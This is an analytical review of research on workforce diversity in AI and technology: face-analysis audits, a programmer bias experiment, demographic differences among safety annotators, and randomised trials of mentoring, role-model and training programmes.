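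The largest increases in the number of languages covered by translation tools came from American companies. In 2022, Meta released a translation model that covered 55 African languages, when, by its count, common translation tools supported fewer than 25. Google added 110 languages to its service in 2024, about a quarter of them African. Both companies took up the problem without a mostly African workforce, though both consulted native speakers. They also had computing power that no volunteer network could match.

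*The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 language models and found that together they supported 42 African languages, about 2% of the total. Only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy had consistent support. The share of people covered is much higher than 2%, because a few languages have tens of millions of speakers each. However, a model may handle a language badly even if it is listed as supported.

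The Masakhane network is good evidence that speakers will work on their own languages when they get tools and colleagues, and that they produce things others hadn't. It is weaker evidence that coverage of those languages would have stayed low without the network, because free cloud computing, models pretrained on many languages and new grants for African datasets all arrived within a few years of its founding, and there is no comparable group of languages without a network to serve as a control.

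### Choice, money and steering

Kozlowski's study and the AI studies count authors by topic, so they cannot distinguish between the reasons researchers work on a subject. A Black scientist who studies health disparities may have chosen the subject because of a relative's illness, or taken it up because a department advertised for that expertise or because laboratories in other subjects never answered her emails.

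Tint suggested that friendlier research groups, more female role models, and jobs at large companies that fund fairness research might steer women towards the topic. He also suggested that people whose languages lack data may move into research on linguistic diversity because standard tasks are closed to them. He did not test any of these explanations.

In *What Happens Before?*, Milkman, Akinola and Chugh (2015) used the same method as the hiring experiments, emailing more than 6,500 professors at US universities from fictional students who wanted to discuss doctoral research. Professors responded more often to white men than to all the other students combined, especially in better-paid disciplines. Because students were assigned to professors at random, their interests can't explain the difference, and such unequal access could push people towards some subjects and away from others. Tint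 cited this study to support the idea that professors favour students like themselves, but Milkman and colleagues found no link between the share of women and minorities in a discipline and how much its professors discriminated. Nobody appears to have run the same test on fairness and speech recognition laboratories to see whether the two differ.

Funders also influence which topics are studied. Hoppe and colleagues (2019) found that Black scientists were more likely to propose community and population research to the US National Institutes of Health, and that topic choice explained a little over 20% of their lower success rate. Kozlowski and colleagues overstated this result when they described the gap as "largely explained" by topic. Lauer and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the data and found that reviewers scored these topics about as well as others, but that applications on them mostly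 went to institutes that could fund a smaller share of applications. Scientists of any background who choose topics by their chance of funding would therefore move away from these ones.

Governments have also funded language technology. South Africa's government paid for speech recordings in all 11 official languages at the time, years before Masakhane existed. Icelandic, with fewer than 400,000 speakers, has a state-funded language technology programme, which most African languages with millions of speakers lack.

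Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that scientists needed large sums of money to move even slightly from their usual subjects. Recruiting people who already want to study a neglected problem could therefore cost less than paying existing researchers to switch.

The best causal evidence comes from universities that began admitting women for reasons unrelated to research. Truffa and Wong (2024), in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, studied 76 all-male US universities that made this switch between 1960 and 1990, mostly because they were losing applicants. The universities switched in different years, so Truffa and Wong could compare the change at each one with the trend at others over the same period. This removes the nationwide effect of the women's movement. Three to six years after the switch, a university's researchers were publishing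 44% more papers on gender-related subjects.

The change in the faculty's gender mix explained only 6% of the increase. Researchers who had been there before the switch, nearly all of them men, published 57% more such papers per year after it. Professors added courses on gender, and some began writing papers with female colleagues. In psychology, where researchers often use undergraduates as subjects, the increase was concentrated in experiments.

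People can take up a subject because of whom they teach and work with, as well as because of who they are. This strengthens the case for a broader workforce in one way, since each newcomer may also influence what colleagues study. A narrow workforce could also widen its range of topics through closer contact with students, patients or speakers of other languages. The effect may differ in size in machine learning, where researchers seldom study their own students and a new topic often needs data that nobody has collected.

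## How the make-up of the workforce affects the systems it builds

West and colleagues argued that a field with few women and Black people builds systems that treat those groups worse. The people who work on a system can affect its behaviour in at least three ways. Developers choose the methods and write the code, and they decide what to test before release. Annotators, who are usually not developers, label the data. A skewed workforce could do harm in one of these ways but not another, and some are easier to change than others. A company can recruit a more varied group of annotators within weeks, but changing the make-up of its engineering staff takes years.

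### What developers test

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known evidence on testing. It audited software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, using the versions sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. Buolamwini was the MIT student whose face earlier software had failed to detect. Gebru had joined Microsoft's research division, so the audit covered her own employer.

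Buolamwini and Gebru needed new photographs because existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women. One set, IJB-A, came from the US government and was meant to be geographically diverse, but only 22 of its 500 people were darker-skinned women. A program could get all 22 wrong and still score 95.6%. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". The table gives the share of each group whose gender the software got wrong.

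| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The 6.0% for Face++ doesn't fit the company's totals for all women and all lighter-skinned people, which imply an error of 9% or 10%.)

Overall accuracy was between 88% and 94%, so a company that published only that figure would have hidden the higher error rate for darker-skinned women. Differences in photo quality between countries don't explain the gap. In the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and made no errors on the other groups.

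Face++ is a Chinese company, so white developers can't be the whole explanation. A broader failure to check for differences in accuracy between groups is more likely. None of the three companies gave accuracy figures on standard gender tests in its documentation. In 2015 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, found that nine programs were 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points less accurate on women than on men. But NIST used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of the ten countries it included was in Africa or the Caribbean.

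The case therefore fits D'Ignazio and Klein's "privilege hazard" well, because the person who ran the test that others hadn't was someone such software had failed. As a rough illustration of how a workforce's make-up could matter, suppose that a team of ten notices a fault only if it affects one of its members. About 13% of the US population is Black, so a team picked at random from that population has a 75% chance of including at least one Black person. Black people receive 2.6% of new computer science doctorates among US residents of known race, and for a team picked at random from a pool with that share, the chance falls to 23%. A company can avoid relying on chance by testing on a balanced set of faces, but someone has to think of building the set.

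All three companies released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and found that the error for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. They also tested two companies that the first audit had left out, and found errors of 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos. The staff of the first three companies are unlikely to have changed much in 15 months, so mostly the same people reduced the error after outsiders measured it. The Kairos result also suggests that one person's background may not be enough to prevent such errors. Its founder and chief executive at the time, Brian Brackeen, is Black and had spoken publicly about racial bias in face recognition.

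IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its gender-guessing feature. NIST's later tests mostly cover a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. *Demographic Effects* (2019), NIST's report on 189 programs, found that many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often in some groups as in others. These false matches were most common among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, though the most accurate programs had much smaller gaps between groups. In 2024 NIST tested six programs that estimate age from a face, and their errors were almost always larger for women than for men.

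In NIST's 2019 results, several programs from China made few false matches on East Asian faces, which is weak evidence that developers' location matters. Their developers probably had more photographs of East Asian people as well as more East Asian colleagues, so separating the effect of the staff from the effect of the data requires an experiment.

### How developers write the system

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports such an experiment with about 400 programmers. Most were students in a university machine learning bootcamp, and 60 were freelance engineers with nearly four years' experience on average. Of the students, 31% had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company.

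Each participant wrote a program to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from biographical details of the kind found in a job application. The data came from an international survey that tests the skills of representative samples of adults, so the researchers knew everyone's true score. Participants then applied their programs to 20,000 new people, producing 8.2 million predictions in all.

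The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four groups:

- The control group received biased training data. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), who registered the plan under a similar title, described it as a "dataset of convenience" in which people fitted stereotypes about who is good at mathematics, to women's disadvantage.
- A second group received representative data.
- A third received the biased data with a simple reminder that it might be biased.
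- A fourth received the biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples.

They also varied the rewards at random within each group. For example, some students had to reach a higher accuracy to pass the assignment, and some could earn more extra credit.

Cowgill and colleagues measured bias by comparing predictions with true scores. They also gave each program pairs of imaginary candidates identical except for gender, and checked whether the predictions differed.

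Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of representative data came from its effect on the programmers, who worked longer and responded more to the rewards. Reminders made programs more accurate, but mainly by making their predictions less erratic rather than less biased. The technical guide helped programmers who understood it, but most recipients didn't follow its advice and wrote worse programs than people who had received only the reminder.

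The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people with low scores on an implicit association test (a timed sorting task meant to detect unconscious links between gender and careers) wrote less biased programs. A VentureBeat headline gave the opposite impression: *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*.

The result on gender deserves some weight, because about 115 of the participants were women and everyone did the same task. The result on race is much weaker, because half of the participants were East Asian and only about 5% were Black or Latino. That is around 20 people, or five in each experimental group. The experiment also covers only how programmers write the system. The researchers had already chosen the problem, supplied the data and set a fair test, so programmers had little chance to ask for better data or think of another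 test.

Two programs written by men tended to be wrong about the same people, more so than a program written by a man and one written by a woman. Averaging across genders therefore made predictions more accurate. The invented example below shows why, using the number of points by which each program overestimates (+) or underestimates (−) four candidates.

| Candidate | First man | Second man | Woman | Average of the two men | Average of first man and woman |
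|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| B | −10 | −10 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| C | +10 | +10 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| D | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Each program on its own is wrong by 10 points every time, so the woman's is no more accurate than the men's. Averaging the predictions of the two men's programs leaves the error at 10 points. Averaging those of the first man's program and the woman's cuts the typical error to 5 points, because their errors cancel out for candidates B and C.

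Real errors are neither identical nor completely unrelated. If each program's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between the two programs' errors is ρ, then

standard deviation of the averaged error = σ × √[(1 + ρ) / 2]

With σ at 10 points, a correlation of 0.8 gives 9.5 points, a correlation of 0.4 gives 8.4, and no correlation gives 7.1.

Averaging can make predictions more accurate without making them fairer. If both programs also underestimate every woman by 5 points, their average does too. The gain in accuracy doesn't require a difference in gender. Two men who use different methods may make equally unrelated errors, and a company can check this by comparing their predictions. Teams usually write one program together instead of averaging several, and the experiment did not test whether a mixed team that works this way does better.

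Research on teams in general gives little reason to expect a large effect. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from many kinds of work. More demographically diverse teams performed slightly better on average, but the correlation was below 0.1, so diversity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in performance. Diversity in professional background or ways of thinking had similarly small effects.

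### How annotators label the data

Developers often use people's judgements to train or test a system, for example on whether a comment is insulting or a chatbot's answer is safe. They typically ask three to five annotators about each item and keep the majority's answer. The views of a small group can then disappear from the data even if its members agree with one another. Women are underrepresented among engineers but make up about half of American annotators. Annotators can still be unrepresentative in race, country or outlook.

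*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that Google researchers built to study such differences. It contains conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, 123 Americans, chosen to give a mix of ages and racial groups, each rated the same 350 conversations. They answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a rating of unsafe. The researchers discarded the work of 19 raters as careless, for instance because they had answered too fast, which left 104. In a second part, raters in the United States and India gave 60 to 70 ratings to each of 990 conversations.

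Trained safety staff also judged the 350 conversations, and disagreed with the majority of the ordinary raters on 34% of them. The staff judged 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority judged them safe, and the reverse happened with 4%. Professional training can therefore greatly affect a rater's judgements, whatever their background.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) opens with a conversation in which a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. A company with only white raters like these would not have flagged the reply by majority vote. With groups this small, though, a gap this wide would appear by chance in some of the 350 conversations they rated. The history of lynching makes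 a real difference plausible here, but a hand-picked example can't show how common such differences are.

Across all the conversations, ratings did not clearly vary by race alone, and the evidence for a gender difference was modest. Some combinations of race and gender showed larger differences. Homan and colleagues estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to see a problem. But the data included only 24 East Asian raters, men and women combined. Allowing for combinations of race with other traits raised the share of variation explained by the model's main variables by only a small amount, from 28.1% to 29.7%. Those variables also included the phase of the study, which made the largest difference. The paper's text and graph contradict each other about whether older raters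 saw more danger or less.

Other studies have found larger differences between groups on some questions and none on others. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot replies. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. The researchers then trained models on the ratings of different groups, and the models behaved differently, which shows that the choice of annotators can change a product as well as its training data.

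*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant difference between men and women in whether they labelled tweets as sexist, but significant differences between ethnic groups. The odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for white annotators, and 0.46 times as high for Latino annotators. If a white annotator had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, a Black annotator would have an 85% chance and a Latino annotator a 32% chance.

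That is a large difference, but the same study attributed 92% of the variation in labels to the tweets themselves and the remaining 8% to demographics and everything else combined. Many tweets are so clearly sexist or harmless that nearly everyone agrees on them, so an annotator's background affects the label only in borderline cases. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found a similar pattern in labels on American election content. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the link between political outlook and labelling something as hate speech was 0.17. Links with education and area of residence were at most 0.15. Republicans applied the hate speech label more often than other political groups, which a developer relying on stereotypes might not have expected.

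A stricter test is whether someone's demographics help predict how they will label a new item. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets, including the 350 DICES conversations, into one with about 147,000 labels from 2,614 people. They trained a language model to predict each person's labels for offensiveness, politeness, safety and similar qualities. For people already in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions somewhat, but adding an arbitrary identification number for each person improved them far more. For people the model had not seen, demographics barely improved on predictions from the text alone.

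A rare combination of traits can identify a single person. If the data contain only one Latina in her forties with a college degree, the model can learn her personal habits from those traits without learning anything about Latinas in general. However, the DICES data contain only 104 people, which may be too few for a model to learn a real but subtle pattern.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) examines statistically how annotators' traits affect their labels in four datasets of hateful or offensive English text. The method pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, so only fairly clear ones remain. It also gives each annotator a personal baseline, because otherwise a few unusually strict women who each label 50 comments could make women in general look strict. In two of the datasets, no annotator trait had a clear effect on its own, although earlier work on one of those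 two had found differences between demographic groups.

The remaining factors were mostly features of the text, people's attitudes, and combinations of person and text. For example, older annotators reacted more strongly than younger ones to hateful words. Age also interacted with ideology, with older conservatives giving lower hate speech ratings on average and older liberals giving higher ones. In one dataset, the only traits with a consistent effect were opinions about the comment itself, such as whether the site should remove it. That result is close to circular, since people who want a comment removed will tend to call it toxic.

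In another of the four datasets, *D3CODE* (2024), 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive social media comments were. Maurer and colleagues split these raters into two similar halves and analysed each separately. The only trait with a clear effect of its own in both halves was a moral attitude, how much a person cares about protecting vulnerable people. Only about half of all the clear effects appeared in both halves. A company could therefore find a pattern in the labels from one demographically balanced set of annotators and not find it in the next set.

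*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) examined how closely language models' answers to multiple-choice questions matched individual Europeans' values. A person's country explained about as much of the variation as all their demographic traits together, and differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for the make-up of each population. A company that balances its American annotators by sex and race may therefore still build a model that suits Americans better than people elsewhere. But the study measured finished models, so it can't show whether annotators, training text or something else caused the differences.

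### What practitioners and the public believe

*Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (Malik, Bano and Zowghi, 2025) reports a survey of 61 AI practitioners, conducted in late 2024 for Australia's national science agency. Of these, 67% said that diverse and inclusive teams help to reduce bias, 59% that they improve problem-solving and 57% that they increase creativity. Only 10% thought that such teams had little or no effect. More respondents, 87%, said that diverse data reduces bias, which fits the experiment's finding that data matters more than the programmer. But only 41% said that their organisations audited data for bias.

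Malik and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and social media, so people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. Even a random sample of 61 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The survey also doesn't show what kind of person is sceptical. Malik and colleagues noted that 67% of those who saw little or no effect were men, but so were 67% of all respondents, and there were only about six sceptics.

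In a survey of more than 5,000 US adults, both men and women tended to say that men's needs and perspectives were better represented in AI development and in what AI systems produce. Women also trusted AI less than men did. The Shorenstein Center, a media research centre at Harvard, published the findings in *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* in October 2026.

These opinions are weak evidence of how a team's diversity affects its product. A practitioner sees one or two teams and can't know how a different team would have handled the same project. Members of the public usually don't know who built a particular system. If they have heard that men build most AI, they may infer that it serves men better without having noticed any difference themselves. News coverage encourages that inference, since headlines about AI in the Shorenstein Center's sample of US articles named men 14.6 times as often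 as women.

People can be wrong even about their own behaviour. In the same survey, women were more likely than men to say that they had never used AI, but desktop browsing records showed no statistically significant difference between the shares of men and women who had used it. Phone use might explain some of the mismatch. Companies still have a commercial reason to study these opinions, because women who believe that a product was made for men may avoid it, whether or not they are right.

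### Identity as a stand-in for viewpoint or skill

Some people object to this reasoning, arguing that identity is a poor stand-in for viewpoint or skill. Two women may disagree more about whether a remark is insulting than a woman and a man do, and being Black doesn't teach anyone how to audit software. On this view, developers should find a range of opinions by asking people what they think, and improve testing by hiring skilled testers.

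Much of the evidence supports the objection. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics barely helped to predict the labels a new person would give. In the D3CODE data, moral attitudes had a more consistent effect than gender or age. Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that women wrote less biased programs than men.

One reply is that nobody can measure every relevant experience, or even list them in advance. Aroyo and colleagues used demographics as proxies for social experiences that are difficult to measure directly. A rater's age or race is much easier to record. Averages can also hide differences that are concentrated in a few items. The D3CODE data suggest that women rate comments containing slurs about prostitution as more offensive than men do. Maurer and colleagues therefore recommended that many women of different backgrounds label slurs aimed at women, while other items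 may need no special mix of annotators.

The objection that identity is only a proxy for viewpoint is weak when the trait itself exposes the fault. Buolamwini had only to use the software to discover that it couldn't detect her face. Speakers who check translations into their own language are in a similar position.

The reply justifies choosing people with relevant experience for particular tests and labels. It gives much less reason to expect that a given woman or Black engineer will write fairer code, or that one person can represent a group's views. Even the 23 Black raters in DICES are too few to do that. If they had been a random sample of Black Americans, the 70% figure for the lynching conversation would have had a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

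## Mentoring, role models and training courses: what the trials found

A mentoring programme pairs someone who wants to enter or advance in a field with a more experienced person. The organiser screens applicants, matches them with mentors, sets a schedule of meetings and later checks how the participants did. For example, Dare IT, a Polish organisation that helps women move into technology jobs, turns away applicants who already work in technology or lack basic technical skills. Its mentors, all women with technology jobs, read the remaining applications, watch a short video from each applicant and choose whom to mentor. Each pair then meets weekly for four months.

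A mentor may know what interviewers ask and which jobs suit a beginner, and can introduce a mentee to a hiring manager. A mentor's encouragement may keep the mentee applying after repeated rejections, while mock interviews and comments on code give practice. Some programmes also leave participants with a finished project to show employers who doubt their skills. Participants can produce such a project through a cheap online course, but the course can't easily introduce them to hiring managers.

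None of the trials described here was limited to people entering machine learning or data science. The closest covers technology jobs in general, and the others come from economics, engineering, health care and schools.

### Why a success rate needs a comparison group

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a course with 100 places, and that 200 of them would find a data job within a year without it. The selectors are good at spotting promise, so 60 of the 100 people they admit are among those 200. A year later, 65 of the 100 have data jobs, as do 140 (16%) of the 900 rejected applicants. The organiser can truthfully report that its graduates were four times as likely as rejected applicants to find a data job, although only five graduates found one because of the course.

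A randomised trial avoids this selection effect by using a lottery to choose among suitable applicants. The losers' outcomes then show roughly what would have happened to the winners without the programme.

Mentoring can look much more effective than it is when mentors choose whom to mentor. *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women* (Athey and Palikot, 2022) describes a Dare IT trial in which each mentor named two preferred applicants and a lottery gave one of them the place. About a year after applying, 52% of the mentored women had technology jobs, compared with 43% of those who lost the lottery and 19% of those no mentor had picked. These figures leave out women whose online profiles didn't give the month they started a job. Comparing the mentored women with those no mentor had picked would suggest a benefit of 33 percentage points, but 24 of those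 points come from the mentors' choices.

Adjusting for family background may not remove the bias in comparing girls who apply to a programme with girls who don't. In Carlana and Fort's *Hacking Gender Stereotypes*, girls who applied to coding clubs differed from other girls, even though the two groups' parents had similar education and jobs.

### Moving into technology jobs in Poland

Athey and Palikot tested Dare IT's mentoring against a cheaper portfolio course called Challenges. The mentoring trial began with 302 women. Four who had won places found technology jobs before the programme started, and the women paired with them took their places. This left 151 mentored women and 147 in the comparison group.

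The portfolio course cost about $15 per person. Every two weeks for three months, participants completed an assignment designed by people in the industry and received expert feedback. They finished with a complete app design or a working front end, the part of an application that users see. The researchers gave 200 of 425 applicants a place by lottery. They checked the applicants' LinkedIn profiles for a year, without knowing who was in which group.

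| | Mentoring | Portfolio course |
|---|---|---|
| Had a technology job after a year, with the programme | 61% | 38% |
| Had a technology job after a year, without it | 46% | 27% |
| Difference | 15 points | 11 points |
| Approximate 95% confidence interval | 4 to 26 points | 2 to 21 points |

Both effects are large for such short programmes. Athey and Palikot cite a review of more than 200 studies, which found that training for unemployed people usually has almost no effect on employment in the short term. IPA (2026), a research organisation that works mainly in poorer countries, likewise concluded that traditional in-person training has had limited effects on women's employment. But the Polish applicants already had technical skills and needed help getting hired, so the results provide little evidence about how such programmes would affect beginners.

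About half of the mentoring effect came from women taking technology jobs instead of other jobs. Mentoring raised the share with any new job by only 8 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Relying on LinkedIn is a possible weakness, because mentors who teach networking may also persuade women to keep their profiles up to date. If that explained the result, mentored women should also have listed more jobs outside technology, but they listed fewer. In a follow-up survey, mentored women reported more job offers and higher pay, but they supplied 111 of the 162 responses, so the two groups of respondents may not be comparable.

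Mentoring seems to have worked partly through contacts. It added about 53 LinkedIn connections per woman, while the portfolio course had no detectable effect on connections. Mentors with management experience raised their mentees' chance of getting a technology job by 26 percentage points, and other mentors had almost no effect. The portfolio course raised that chance by 28 points for women with less than five years' work experience and had no detectable effect for the rest. This may be because a project makes up for a short work history.

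Mentoring raised the share of mothers with technology jobs by 35 percentage points, and the share of other women by 7. Only about 77 mothers took part, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. About 59% of mentored mothers and 60% of other mentored women had technology jobs, so a report on graduates alone would have suggested that the programme worked equally well for both.

The trial counted data analysts as technology workers, and its registration, *Mentoring program experiment*, also includes data scientists. But the trial counted app designers, project managers and most other staff at technology companies too, and more than 40% of the women in the mentoring trial were aiming for design work. The result is therefore relevant to data science but does not test it directly.

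### Women economists and engineering students

The American Economic Association's CeMENT programme is much shorter. It is a two-day workshop where groups of four or five women in junior university posts meet one or two senior women economists who work on similar subjects. Each group spends about an hour on each participant's research, and everyone attends panels on publishing, grants and getting tenure (a permanent post).

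Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, followed 365 women who applied to workshops between 2004 and 2014. A lottery gave 202 of them a place. Of the 163 who lost, 28 attended a later workshop, which made the two groups more alike. Ginther and colleagues therefore compared the women by their first lottery result and scaled up the difference. In the simplest version of this method:

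effect of attending = difference between the lottery groups / (1 − 28/163)

This raises the difference by about a fifth. It is safer than comparing everyone who attended with everyone who didn't, because women who applied again may have been more determined.

By autumn 2018, the workshop had raised participants' chance of holding a tenured or tenure-track post by 11 percentage points, from a sample average of 74%, and their chance of having tenure at one of the world's top 50 economics departments by 9 points, from an average of 13%. But it did not detectably increase the number of women with tenure, because participants were 12 points less likely to have it at an unranked institution. The workshop seems to have kept women in academic careers and helped some of them win tenure at better-known departments.

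Participants also published about 1.6 more papers before the tenure decision, where the average was 7.3. An earlier report, *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010), found larger effects, with the first group of participants having three additional publications after five years. The two measures differ, but promising early results from small trials often shrink as more people take part.

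The best-known trial of mentoring in engineering began with 150 new female students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Researchers randomly assigned each student to a female mentor, a male mentor or no mentor. The mentors were engineering students in their last two years, and the pairs typically met four times. To avoid attracting only people who wanted a mentor, the researchers told participants that the study was about experiences in engineering.

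Dennehy and Dasgupta published the early results in 2017. After a year, every woman with a female mentor was still studying engineering, compared with 82% of those with a male mentor and 89% of those with no mentor. *Female peer mentors early in college have lasting positive impacts* (Wu, Thiem and Dasgupta, 2022) reports on the same women up to a year after graduation.

| Outcome | Female mentor | Male mentor | No mentor |
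|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering internship | 82% | 65% | 61% |
| Engineering degree | 79% | 71% | 66% |
| Any science, technology, engineering or mathematics degree | 92% | 78% | 81% |

The difference in engineering degrees was small enough to be due to chance. Some women with female mentors had moved to subjects such as computer science and mathematics, which could be a gain for data science. Women with female mentors were more likely to complete a degree in some technical subject than women in the other two groups combined (p = 0.043). The comparison with unmentored women alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.092) and depends on the choices of about six women.

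Female mentors did not improve their mentees' grades. Women with female mentors kept their confidence in engineering, while it fell in the other two groups. This fits the idea that mentoring can affect careers without teaching technical skills. The internship result is also promising, but it relies on reports from 125 of the women, and a trial this small needs repeating.

### All-women training groups

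Organisers also have to decide whether women should train together or alongside men. In *With a Little Help from My (Girl) Friends*, Melin, Yang and Goulas (2026) studied 2,749 unemployed American women on an online platform that prepares people for certificates in health care and information technology. The platform randomly assigned 2,305 of them to all-women groups of six and 444 to mixed groups of six.

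In the all-women groups, 76% finished on time, compared with 67% in the mixed groups, and 15% earned a certificate, compared with 8%. Among those with certificates, 24% from the all-women groups and 9% from the mixed groups found work in their field. Messages between members of the all-women groups contained more personal conversation and more help, such as exam tips and job leads.

The employment result is much weaker than the size of the trial suggests. At most about 36 women in the mixed groups earned certificates, so the 9% represents about three people. Women in all-women groups also took longer courses, an average of 17.7 weeks against 15.5, which is a bigger gap than random assignment would normally produce. The differences in completion and certification remained after Melin and colleagues adjusted for course length. Because every participant was assigned to a group, the trial can't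 show whether joining one is better than studying alone.

*Does Course Structure Increase STEM Employment for Women and Underrepresented Minorities* (2024) compared coding courses run by LaunchCode, an American training organisation, and found a similar result. Participants in the Women+ course were about twice as likely as the comparison group to finish both the course and an apprenticeship. But differences in who joined each course could also explain this.

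### Role models and recruitment messages

A role model may spend only an hour with the people she is meant to influence. *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?* (Breda, Grenet and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest trial of this approach, which covered 19,451 students in 98 high schools around Paris. The researchers randomly chose half of the classes for a visit from one of 56 women scientists. Each visitor described her career, showed two short videos and discussed jobs and stereotypes.

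Among girls in the final year of the science track, the visits raised enrolment in mostly male subjects, such as mathematics, computer science and engineering, by 3.4 percentage points from a base of 17%. Enrolment in selective science and technology programmes rose by 3.1 percentage points from a base of 11%. The gains were mostly among girls who were good at mathematics. Visits to students two years younger had no detectable effect on whether they chose the science track, where girls were already 47% of students.

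The visits made students less likely to believe that men are naturally better at mathematics, but also had the unwanted effect of making them more likely to think that women dislike science or face discrimination in it. Breda and colleagues found that visitors had more effect when they made scientific careers attractive without dwelling on how few women have them.

Half of the visitors worked for the cosmetics company L'Oréal, whose foundation ran the programme and helped to pay for the study. These employees influenced girls' choices more than the visiting academic researchers did. Registration was first come, first served, so visitors were not randomly matched with classes, and this comparison is less reliable than the one between visited and unvisited classes.

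Role models have also influenced choices at university. In a trial at Southern Methodist University in Texas, visits from two carefully chosen former students made women more likely to major in economics (Porter and Serra, 2020, cited by Breda and colleagues).

Basiglio, Del Boca and Pronzato (2024) tested a programme called Coding Girls in 28 classes at ten schools in Turin. It improved both boys' and girls' programming but had no clear effect on girls' interest in studying technical subjects. A trial this small could easily miss a 3-point change like the one in France, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

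Changing an advertisement costs even less than a school visit. *More Women in Tech?* (Del Carpio and Guadalupe, 2019) tested recruitment messages for a five-month coding course for low-income women, with 5,387 participants across Peru and Mexico. Some women saw general information about the course, while others saw a message that also presented a successful woman, described what women could earn and promised access to a network of other women. The fuller message raised the application rate from 7% to 15%.

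The published version of *More Women in Tech?* reports that the extra applicants included some of the most able, but that average cognitive test scores fell. Such a message would benefit a course that admits only the best applicants, while a course that admits everybody might have to provide more support. More applications also don't guarantee more graduates or more people in technology jobs.

### Programmes for data science and AI

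AI4ALL, an American non-profit, runs Ignite, a free online programme for undergraduates. Teams spend 13 weeks building a machine learning project, with weekly workshops and help from student mentors. They then spend seven weeks on job applications and mock technical interviews, with feedback from people who work in AI, and present their projects to recruiters at a one-day event. According to AI4ALL's *College Student Program*, applicants must already study computing, data science or a related subject and know basic programming, statistics and linear algebra. Ignite therefore can't directly affect which degree students choose, the stage at which most of the gap between men and women opens.

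AI4ALL has grown quickly. It taught 402 students in 2023–24, according to *The Next Generation of AI Leaders Starts Here*, and accepted 1,504 of 3,092 applicants between July 2024 and December 2025, according to its *From Access to Advancement* (2026). Of those accepted, 59% were women or non-binary and 55% were Black, Latino or Indigenous; 25% were in both groups and about 11% were in neither. Its Ignite programme became a summer programme in 2026, running from May to October that year. Local AI4ALL courses for high-school students also continue. The summer course at UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, accepted 12 of 41 applicants (UCSF, 2026).

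The share of Ignite students who completed their projects rose from 38% in autumn 2024 to 73% in summer 2025. AI4ALL credited better onboarding and changes to its website and tools. The season may also have helped, because most students have fewer classes in summer.

AI4ALL also reported that its graduates "get hired at 2x national rate". It compared the 68% of surveyed graduates who had found a technology internship or a full-time job with the 30% of recent American graduates working in their field. But the national figure covers every subject and excludes internships, and AI4ALL chose students who already had technical skills. In its more detailed survey, 152 of 233 respondents had found internships. AI4ALL had accepted 1,504 people, so many must be missing from that survey, and those with good news may have been more likely to reply.

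AI4ALL could run a better test by allocating its last few hundred places by lottery, which would create a comparison group like the one in Poland. In 2025 it put 604 applicants on a waiting list, and its chief executive, Bo Young Lee, described them as just as motivated and ready as those it admitted.

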